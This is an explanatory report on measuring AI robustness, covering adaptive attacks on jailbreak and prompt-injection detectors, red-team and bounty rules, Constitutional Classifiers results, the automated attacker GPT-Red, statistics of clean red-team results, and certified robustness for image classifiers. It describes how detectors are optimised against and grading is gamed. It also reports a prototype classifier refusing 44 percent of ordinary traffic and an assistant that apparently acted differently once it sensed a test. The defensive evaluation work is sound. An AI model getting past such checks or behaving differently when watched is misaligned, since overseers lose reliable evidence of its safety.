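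For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the MTK detector, set each detector's threshold to allow 5 percent false alarms on ordinary prompts and then optimised attacks against it with full access to the model and the detector. These are the results on Llama 2 7B:

| Detector | Detects attacks that ignore it | Detects attacks aimed at it | False alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words |
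|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 9% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 2% |

On a second model, Vicuna 7B, the first four detectors flagged none of the attacks aimed at them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such detectors both miss optimised attacks and flag innocent prompts, so moving the threshold cannot help. That describes HSF well, but HiddenDetect and SaP missed attacks while raising few false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words. In the static test, SelfDefend, which uses a language model as the detector, detected 99 percent of jailbreaks but also flagged 55 percent of these harmless prompts. Training it on similar prompts lowered the false-alarm rate to 26 percent.

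### Defences that held, and their budgets

Some defences survived an adaptive test, at least in part.

| Defence | Attacker's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 15,000 attacks | No leaks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 queries; largest budget | Resisted 87%; 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 attempts per task | Resisted 69% |
| MTK | Optimisation with full access | Flagged 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna |
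| Sanitizer | Fixed attacks, then ten adaptive rounds | Resisted 70% |

The output filter comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports campaigns of up to 500 rounds to make a model disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed. The strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds before failing almost completely, so a test that stopped at 200 rounds would not have broken them. The filter's perfect score is encouraging, but only for secrets that a company can list in advance.

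MTK's score should be treated with more caution. It ranks a prompt's neighbours, and a ranking has no usable gradient, so Zhang and colleagues had to optimise a smooth substitute for it. Athalye and colleagues often found that a better substitute broke defences without usable gradients. MTK may be an exception, but only its developers have run this test, and an independent group should also try to break it.

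The Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites the output of an agent's tools to remove anything that looks like an injection. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reported no successful attacks against it on AgentDojo's standard test. They then attacked it in three stages on one part of the benchmark, moving to the next stage only when the last had failed. The standard attacks again never succeeded, seven deceptive templates succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases, and ten rounds of adaptive attack added 17.5 percentage points. PromptArmor, a rival defence with a published attack success rate of 0.47 percent, failed in 75.5 percent of cases, and the seven templates accounted for 64 of those percentage points. Much of the gap between published and adaptive success rates may therefore come from weak older attacks, which a better static test would also reveal.

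Ten rounds are too few to show whether the Sanitizer would still do well at 800. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took 13 queries against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than 80 against some protected models.

Nasr and colleagues left out plan-first designs such as CaMeL, the kind Willison endorses, because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against such designs. These designs also make agents less useful. In figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues compiled, an agent with CaMeL completed 54 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83 percent for an undefended one.

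### A checklist for an adaptive test

A company can use these failures to judge a vendor's adaptive test or to plan its own.

1. Tell the attackers how the defence works and let them query it. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for human testers too. Secrecy may slow real attackers down, but the result should not depend on it.
2. Attack the detector and the model together. Count a success only if the harmful action happens before an alarm that would have stopped it.
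3. Fix the threshold beforehand, and report false alarms and completed tasks next to the attack success rate. Otherwise a developer can buy robustness by blocking everything, as the retrained WARD nearly did.
4. Run the same attack on the undefended system. If it fails there as well, the test has measured a weak attack.
5. Resend the original attacks as often as the adaptive attacker is allowed to try, to separate learning from repetition.
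6. Keep raising the budget until the curve has been flat for a long stretch, and publish several points on it, in queries and in money.
7. Use at least two kinds of attack, one of them run by people.
8. Look for results that make no sense. An attacker with more knowledge should not do worse than one with less, and an optimised search should beat random guessing. If not, the search is probably broken.
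9. Read the successes. An attack program in the study by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score with repetitive text that said nothing about the defence's robustness, so they checked the attacks by hand.
10. When comparing two models or detectors, change one thing at a time. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, takes this approach in a study of 14 models.

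Zhang and colleagues calculate the chance that a jailbreak both works and escapes detection by multiplying the attack success rate by the miss rate. For MTK on Llama 2, that gives 0.72 × 0.24, or 17 percent. This method is right only if detection and success are independent, and in the email contest detected attacks were about seven times as likely to have worked as undetected ones. Counting the attacks that both worked and escaped detection avoids the assumption.

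Even a test that meets all ten conditions cannot prove that a defence is robust. If the test fails to break the defence, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attempt.

### How strong an attacker to assume

An owner could fairly object that no production system faces an attacker like the one in these experiments. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which someone emailing the assistant would never see. They also let it make 800 attempts without blocking the sender. They accept that they set out to measure only whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break.

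Security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. Some defences, such as encryption, do rely on limits to the attacker's computing power, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer comparable protection.

The reply is persuasive for a widely used detector. An attacker can download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard or PIGuard and practise on a private copy, where they can see the score and no one blocks their attempts. One day of computing then yields attacks to use against every company that runs the same product. Models also often share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 28 percent of the tasks. Attackers rarely needed a nearly unlimited query budget, with medians of 21 to 46 queries against the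 four detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Cost still matters, because many attackers will give up or choose another target. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model against attacks that adapted during training. This cut attack success rates by about a factor of ten and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. Those averages exclude failed searches, which the attacker also pays for. If one search in ten succeeds and each failure costs $50, a success costs about $485. That would deter someone who wants to send a prank email, but not a fraudster who expects $40,000 from a diverted payment.

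The company can estimate what a successful attack on its assistant would be worth, find that amount on a curve of success rate against attacker spending, and read off the success rate. It therefore doesn't have to decide whether the unlimited attacker is realistic. Only evidence from live traffic can show how many real attackers spend close to that much.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, though limited, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results suggest checking whether a given detector blocks even those. Against the fixed template, a very simple attack, PIGuard cut the success rate from 30 percent to zero and Protect AI halved it, but PromptGuard lowered it by only four percentage points and Model Armor by two.

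## Running red teams and bounties and reading their results

An adaptive test needs people or programs to adapt the attacks. If the email company hires a red team, it has to decide what the attackers may attack, what to tell them, what to pay for and when to stop. Changing any of these rules can turn a failed test into a passed one.

### Writing the rules

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, discuss the choice of team, its access and its instructions as design decisions. The email company's rules might read as follows:

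> Six outside testers each get 40 hours and their own copy of the assistant, filled with invented mail. They know how the detector works but cannot see its score. A tester succeeds by using any method to get the assistant to send a planted file outside the company or misstate a payment in a summary before any alarm goes off. The exercise ends after a combined 240 hours of testing, whatever the testers have found.

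The words "by whatever method" matter because a narrow scope can hide a weakness. In July 2026 the evaluator Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's coding agent on 72 injection scenarios that the company had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in "auto mode", where a classifier decides which of the agent's commands may run. Weeks later, Willison reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80 percent of the time. A reader objected that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed planted instructions. The attack may therefore have been outside the scope of the test, but it can still compromise a user's computer.

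Pay influences what testers look for. In the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues, $200 went to whoever found the shortest successful prompt for each challenge, which rewarded refining a known attack. A 2025 competition by the security company Gray Swan awarded prizes for the number of breaks, for being first to break a particular model on a particular goal, and for reporting harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. Prizes for first breaks encourage testers to try goals that nobody has reached.

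The company should fix the stopping point in advance because attackers may succeed only late in the test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demo in which the system withstood every attack for five days. Four participants then got through all eight levels on the sixth and seventh days, which a five-day demo would have missed.

### Constitutional Classifiers from prototype to production

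That demo was one of several tests of Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that check prompts and responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers, so one lucky response is less dangerous than a universal jailbreak.

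Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first bounty. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and told them how the system worked. About 183 of those invited took an active part. Each report had to use one strategy on ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as a typical answer from an unguarded model. For most of the programme, testers could revise a report once after feedback. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

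None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but many of the best reports came from testers who exploited the grading by rewording questions until they sounded harmless, or by getting very long responses that scored points through sheer volume. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier had raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this against the classifier, but a test of the whole system should count it.

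This prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. An improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a static test, it blocked over 95 percent of jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14 percent.

In the demo that followed, 339 participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Anthropic notes that participants had an easier task than real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and nobody updated the classifiers during the week.

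*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. It classes a break as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and as universal if it gets answers to all eight. Costs in the table are relative to the first system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
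|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then probe and guard together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is impressive. If the first system added about as much to the cost of running the model as the 2025 version did, the last one adds less than 1 percent. The drop in wrongful refusals is smaller than the paper's abstract and introduction suggest, because they compare 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. In the table, refusals fell by only about a third from the first system to the last, and the two systems in between refused less.

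The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate of high-risk breaks, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 breaks, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. At the third system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce one or none almost half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

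The third system's result in the bounty was zero, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Staff, experts, crowds and automated attackers

That footnote is a good argument for using more than one kind of attacker.

| Attackers | What they add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Knowledge of the design and time to test every release | They may share the developers' assumptions and want the product to ship |
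| Outside experts | Skills the company lacks and more independence | They are expensive, and results vary from one expert to another |
| Open competition | Many styles of attack on the same tasks, so that systems can be compared | Effort is uneven, and a few people find most of the good attacks |
| Bounty | A reason for strangers to report what they find | Failed attempts go unrecorded unless the company logs them |
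| Automated red team | Thousands of attempts that the company can repeat after every change | It may rely on a few techniques |

A company with a small budget could have staff run an automated attacker on every release and hire two or three experts before a major one. A public competition makes more sense for a model developer, whose product many other companies will build on.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week competition of this kind, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking agents built on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so they had more information than most real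 attackers.

Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They would have broken it in about 30 if the roughly 12,000 attempts against it had been spread evenly across scenarios, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success. The successes were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, and a company using that model would learn more from a list of those scenarios than from the average success rate.

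For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so a longer competition would probably have found more. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company collecting attacks for a static test should therefore look for ones that have succeeded against the most robust models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) values such contests because they reveal what dedicated attackers can do to models that already resist known static attacks (*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*).

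In an earlier competition, the choice of measure greatly affected how secure the models appeared. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that over 62,000 attempts, or 3.4 percent, succeeded. It also reports that most models failed on nearly every goal within ten queries.

These results go out of date quickly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the agent competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and is now running a three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them.

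### GPT-Red and the models it trains

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers often repeated known attacks or invented new ones that did not work. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is much stronger. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defending models in scenarios that specify what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red gets a reward when its attack works. A defender gets one when it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders learn to resist old attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones.

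By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. On a copy of the Gray Swan competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. The human figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, because contestants divided their time among 13 models and GPT-5.1 was added partway through. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

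OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Because GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, the score is weak evidence of how well the model resists other attackers. If GPT-Red could find 80 of a model's 100 weaknesses and training fixed all 80, the model would get a perfect score against GPT-Red with 20 weaknesses left.

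The average can also hide a weakness to attacks that GPT-Red has already found. An early version discovered attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, which reached success rates of 95 percent or more against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports a rate "below 10%" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could still be many times the overall rate of 0.05 percent.

OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. The testers' results will be most informative if OpenAI keeps some of their attacks out of training, as the PIPETTE experiments did with their test attacks.

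### Targets for a red team and how to game them

Organisations that pay for red-teaming usually want a metric that shows what it achieved, but all the common metrics can improve while the system stays just as vulnerable.

| Target | How to meet it without a safer system | What to report as well |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | Split one weakness into ten reports or, if the aim is a low number, hire a weaker team | Distinct causes and hours worked |
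| Share of attempts blocked | Add crude attempts that were bound to fail | Share of goals reached within a fixed budget |
| Techniques covered | Try every technique once, badly | Success of each technique on a vulnerable system |
| Expert hours to the first success | Hire inexperienced "experts" | The testers' record and the hours of those who failed |
| Time to repair | Block the reported wording and close the ticket | Success of new variants after the repair |

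The share of attempts blocked is the easiest measure to inflate. If 40 of a team's 100 attacks succeed, the system has blocked 60 percent. If the team then adds 700 hopeless attempts and they all fail, the system has blocked 95 percent.

Tracking technique coverage helps with planning because it shows which techniques nobody has tried. Some vendors present a full checklist as protection, and an article listed on Gray Swan's *Latest News* page in August 2026 treats this as a sign of snake oil.

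A short repair time is good only if the repair works. Willison describes an injection attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Its discoverer gave the company 144 days to fix it before publishing, but by then no fix covered the whole class of attack. Blocking only the reported document would have been much faster and made the repair statistics look better.

Expert hours to the first success comes closest to what the email company wants to know, because it measures how much work an attack takes. The person who found the one high-risk break in Anthropic's newest system took 30 hours, while all the participants together spent about 1,736. The total is the better guide to an attacker's expected effort, since most people who try will fail, but it is very imprecise. If breaks occur at a constant rate per hour, one break in 1,736 hours is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000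 hours per break. Only more breaks, or many more hours, would narrow that range.

Dividing hours by breaks also treats every expert's hours as equally productive. A company that uses this target to compare two releases should therefore keep the same team, or at least the same mix of experience, and give it similar time to learn each system.

### Six thousand emails without a leak

A test with no successes is harder to interpret. Roughly 6,000 emails failed to extract the secret from Irarrázaval's assistant. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate below 0.05 percent if the emails were independent attempts by typical attackers, but they were not.

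*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, explains why. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked similar to earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When Irarrázaval announced the challenge on Hacker News as cuchoi (2026), one commenter predicted something like this, because a subtle attack is easier to recognise among twenty clumsy ones. A real injection would more likely arrive among invoices and meeting requests.

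Skipping suspicious mail also makes an assistant safer but less useful. The challenge did not measure how many harmless emails the assistant would have skipped in that state, so nobody knows its false-alarm rate.

The challenge ruled out long exchanges with the assistant. Its only goal was to extract a secret, so it provides no evidence about false payment details in a summary.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with other models. Irarrázaval credits the strength of Claude Opus 4.6 and says he would like to test weaker models too. If the same crowd had quickly extracted the secret from an older model, their failure against Opus 4.6 would be good evidence that it was more robust. If they had failed against the older model as well, the result would mostly show that they were not very good attackers.

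### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns that comparison into a calculation. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign breaks a system whose risk is too high, and q₀ the chance that it breaks one whose risk is acceptable. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Λ is the probability that an unsafe system gives a clean result divided by the probability that an acceptable system does. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, as the absolute value of log₂ Λ, so one bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

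If a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failure gives a Λ of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. An owner who thought the system equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 percent.

Another team also breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems, but it breaks 85 percent of acceptable ones too. One failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five failures in a row give (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, which is 2.92 bits. Five clean campaigns by this team are therefore worth slightly less than one by the first team, even though both have the same success rate against unsafe systems. (Five failures in a row would also be very odd. They would happen about once in 13,000 times with an acceptable system and once in 100,000 with an unsafe one, so the owner should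 first check whether the team was attacking the right machine.)

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If the owner starts with even odds that the assistant is unsafe, and launching an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, clean results have to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. That takes three clean campaigns by the first team or 12 by the second.

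In these calculations, n is the number of campaigns. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one campaign, and counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second campaign must share no notes with the first and must have either a different operator or an automated attacker with a new random starting point. The email company's six testers provide six campaigns at most, and only one if they work together.

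To estimate q₁, the company needs a positive control, such as a copy of the assistant with a known weakness, given to the testers without telling them which copy they have. The weakness should be only just serious enough to make the assistant unacceptable, because any competent team will break a copy with no defences, and that would make q₁ look too high. To estimate q₀, the company would need a copy that it already considers acceptable. If it can't find one, it can assume a high value for q₀, which makes the clean result weaker evidence.

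Running enough controls to estimate q₁ well is expensive. If testers break the vulnerable copy in nine of ten campaigns, the interval for q₁ is still about 60 to 98 percent. With q₀ at 10 percent, one clean campaign could provide anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6 bits of evidence. Controls can also mislead. If the real assistant behaves more carefully because it picks up signs of a test, as Irarrázaval's may have done, a control that doesn't pick them up makes the clean result look stronger than it is.

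The first system in Anthropic's 2026 comparison can serve as a rough control for the last. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the first system and none in 198,000 attempts on the newest classifiers. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find none 32 percent of the time. Even if a truly robust system would never break, the clean result is at most about 1.6 bits of evidence that the newest classifiers are better than the old ones. Counting attempts also overstates the evidence, for the reason Kaur gives, but Anthropic does not report the number of independent campaigns.

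### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

The same formula works for a static test if each prompt is an independent trial. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, assuming that an unsafe model would fail on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent. A result with no failures would then provide 0.38 bits of evidence, which would lower a 50 percent chance that the model is unsafe only to about 44 percent. Matching the 3.17 bits from the single campaign would take roughly 4,400 prompts.

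Static tests are much better at detecting common failures than rare ones. Kaur audited eight widely used suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a model fails on 1 percent of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to reduce its chance of a perfect score below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If it fails on 0.1 percent, the test needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. That model would have a 59 percent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench.

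Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one model fails on 1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent, the eight suites would have a 15 to 59 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reaching an 80 percent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, a clean result gives 3.78 bits of evidence for the safer model and one failure gives 2.77, because the less safe model would fail about five times on average. This doesn't mean that a clean result could outweigh a failure that proves a dangerous ability.

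Kaur acknowledges the paper's limits. The mathematics is old, and the failure rates in the audit are assumptions, since developers publish few. The audit is not a ranking, because one of the eight suites, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts to measure wrongful refusals, and another, SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions. The values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrative and do not come from any real red team. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attackers can find rare failures with far fewer trials than the formula for independent prompts requires, and considers this the most important unanswered question about the results.

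## Measuring robustness by worst-case accuracy and by proof

Every test so far depends on the attacks somebody thought to try, so a better attacker may succeed where a red team failed. Robust accuracy removes that dependence from the definition, though not always from the measurement. The owner specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input, and the model gets credit for an input only if it answers correctly under every one of them. For a classifier f, test inputs x with correct labels y, and a limit ε on the distance d between an input and its altered version,

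robust accuracy = share of test inputs for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The unaltered input is one of the allowed versions, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

Most of this research uses photographs, in which every colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A common limit, written 8/255, lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight, which people hardly notice. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 colour values. With 17 choices per value, one picture has 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, so nobody can check them all.

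Testers search for misleading versions of each input, and any such search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack finds misleading versions of 300 of those. Robust accuracy is at most 65 percent. It may be lower, because the attack may have missed misleading versions of the other 650. If another attack fools the classifier on 100 of them, the upper bound falls to 55 percent.

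### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the allowed range and calculates how the classifier's error changes with each colour value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any value that has left the range. In symbols, each round computes

x_new = clip(x_old + a · sign(gradient of the error)),

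where a is the step size and "clip" does the pulling back. A tester may repeat this 20 or 100 times. With too few rounds, a badly chosen step or a defence that makes the gradients useless, PGD fails and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, leaves the tester few of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail on it. Three follow gradients. The fourth changes random squares of the picture and uses only the classifier's scores, so useless gradients do not stop it. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally published for almost every defence in a large study. It was still the standard tool in September 2026, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) used it.

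The leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Developers might tune their defences to this one set of attacks, so the organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. These were the best results in July 2026:

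| Pictures and allowed change | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Same model under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so there may be better, unsubmitted models.

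On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model. Robustness explains only part of this gap, because the top ordinary models often have better designs. On ImageNet, the robust models trail the best ordinary model by 17.9 percentage points on average, but trail ordinary models of the same design by only 8.5.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Undefended classifiers get nearly every attacked picture wrong, so we assume the ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets all of them wrong. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 7 percent of pictures are attacked. If one picture in 10,000 is attacked, the robust model is better only if a mistake on an attacked picture is more than about 780 times as harmful as a mistake on an unattacked one.

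Both leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a classifier after adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples and teach the classifier to label them correctly. MeanSparse then replaces any feature value close to that feature's average with the average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. This also removes the gradient that attacks follow near the average, but better attacks overcame the same obstacle in several earlier defences. The 75.28 percent might therefore be lower under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

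The highest possible score is also below 100 percent. In a small study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people correctly labelled about 90 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures altered by AutoAttack. The other pictures had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. The paper extrapolated from the methods of 2024 and estimated that a classifier would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in training to match people, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that period's best graphics processors. More computing power alone is therefore unlikely to bring classifiers up to human accuracy, though a better method might.

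### Randomized smoothing

A proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which an attack cannot. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The size of a change to an image is measured by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

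1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the share of copies with that label, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets it. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 copies and a 99.9 percent confidence level. If 99,100 copies say "dog", p is about 0.99.
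4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 that point is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. No change to the input with an L2 distance below 1.16 can alter the majority label, whatever attack method is used.

The guarantee works because an attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case, in which the classifier's mistakes all lie in the direction of the shift. After a shift of distance δ, the correct label still has a probability of at least

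Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).

In the example, a shift of 1 leaves "dog" with a probability of at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63 percent, so it still wins. At a shift of 1.16, this lower bound falls to 50 percent and the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to a network of any size.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least that radius guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

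| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the picture. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reduced this problem in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by running each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can remove noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 percent without retraining. On the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reached 92 percent at radius 1.25. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies only small changes and makes a classifier less accurate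 on ordinary pictures.

Smoothing's 71 percent can't be compared directly with the 62 percent on the ImageNet leaderboard, because the leaderboard allows larger changes to the image in L2 distance. At the usual ImageNet resolution, moving every colour value by the four steps it allows gives an L2 distance of about 6, or 12 times the certified radius.

Certification is slow. In 2019 it took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card, so a service handling a million pictures a day would have needed about 1,270 cards. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, but runs each copy through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label, that maximum is 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.9 for 100,000.

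An owner can avoid most of this computing time by certifying a test set once and using fewer copies for live pictures. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per picture, but the classifier gave no answer 12 percent of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could also cause this by making the vote close.

### What a robust detector would imply

These measures of classifiers also provide a check on detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that flagging an altered picture is closely linked to labelling it correctly, although many developers had assumed that flagging would be easier. A detector that is robust to changes up to distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, but that classifier may be impossibly slow.

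A detector here is a classifier that either gives a label or raises an alarm. It is robust on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every version of x within ε, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. If an attacker alters x by at most ε/2, the new classifier runs the detector on the altered picture and uses any label it gives. If the detector raises an alarm instead, the new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector labels.

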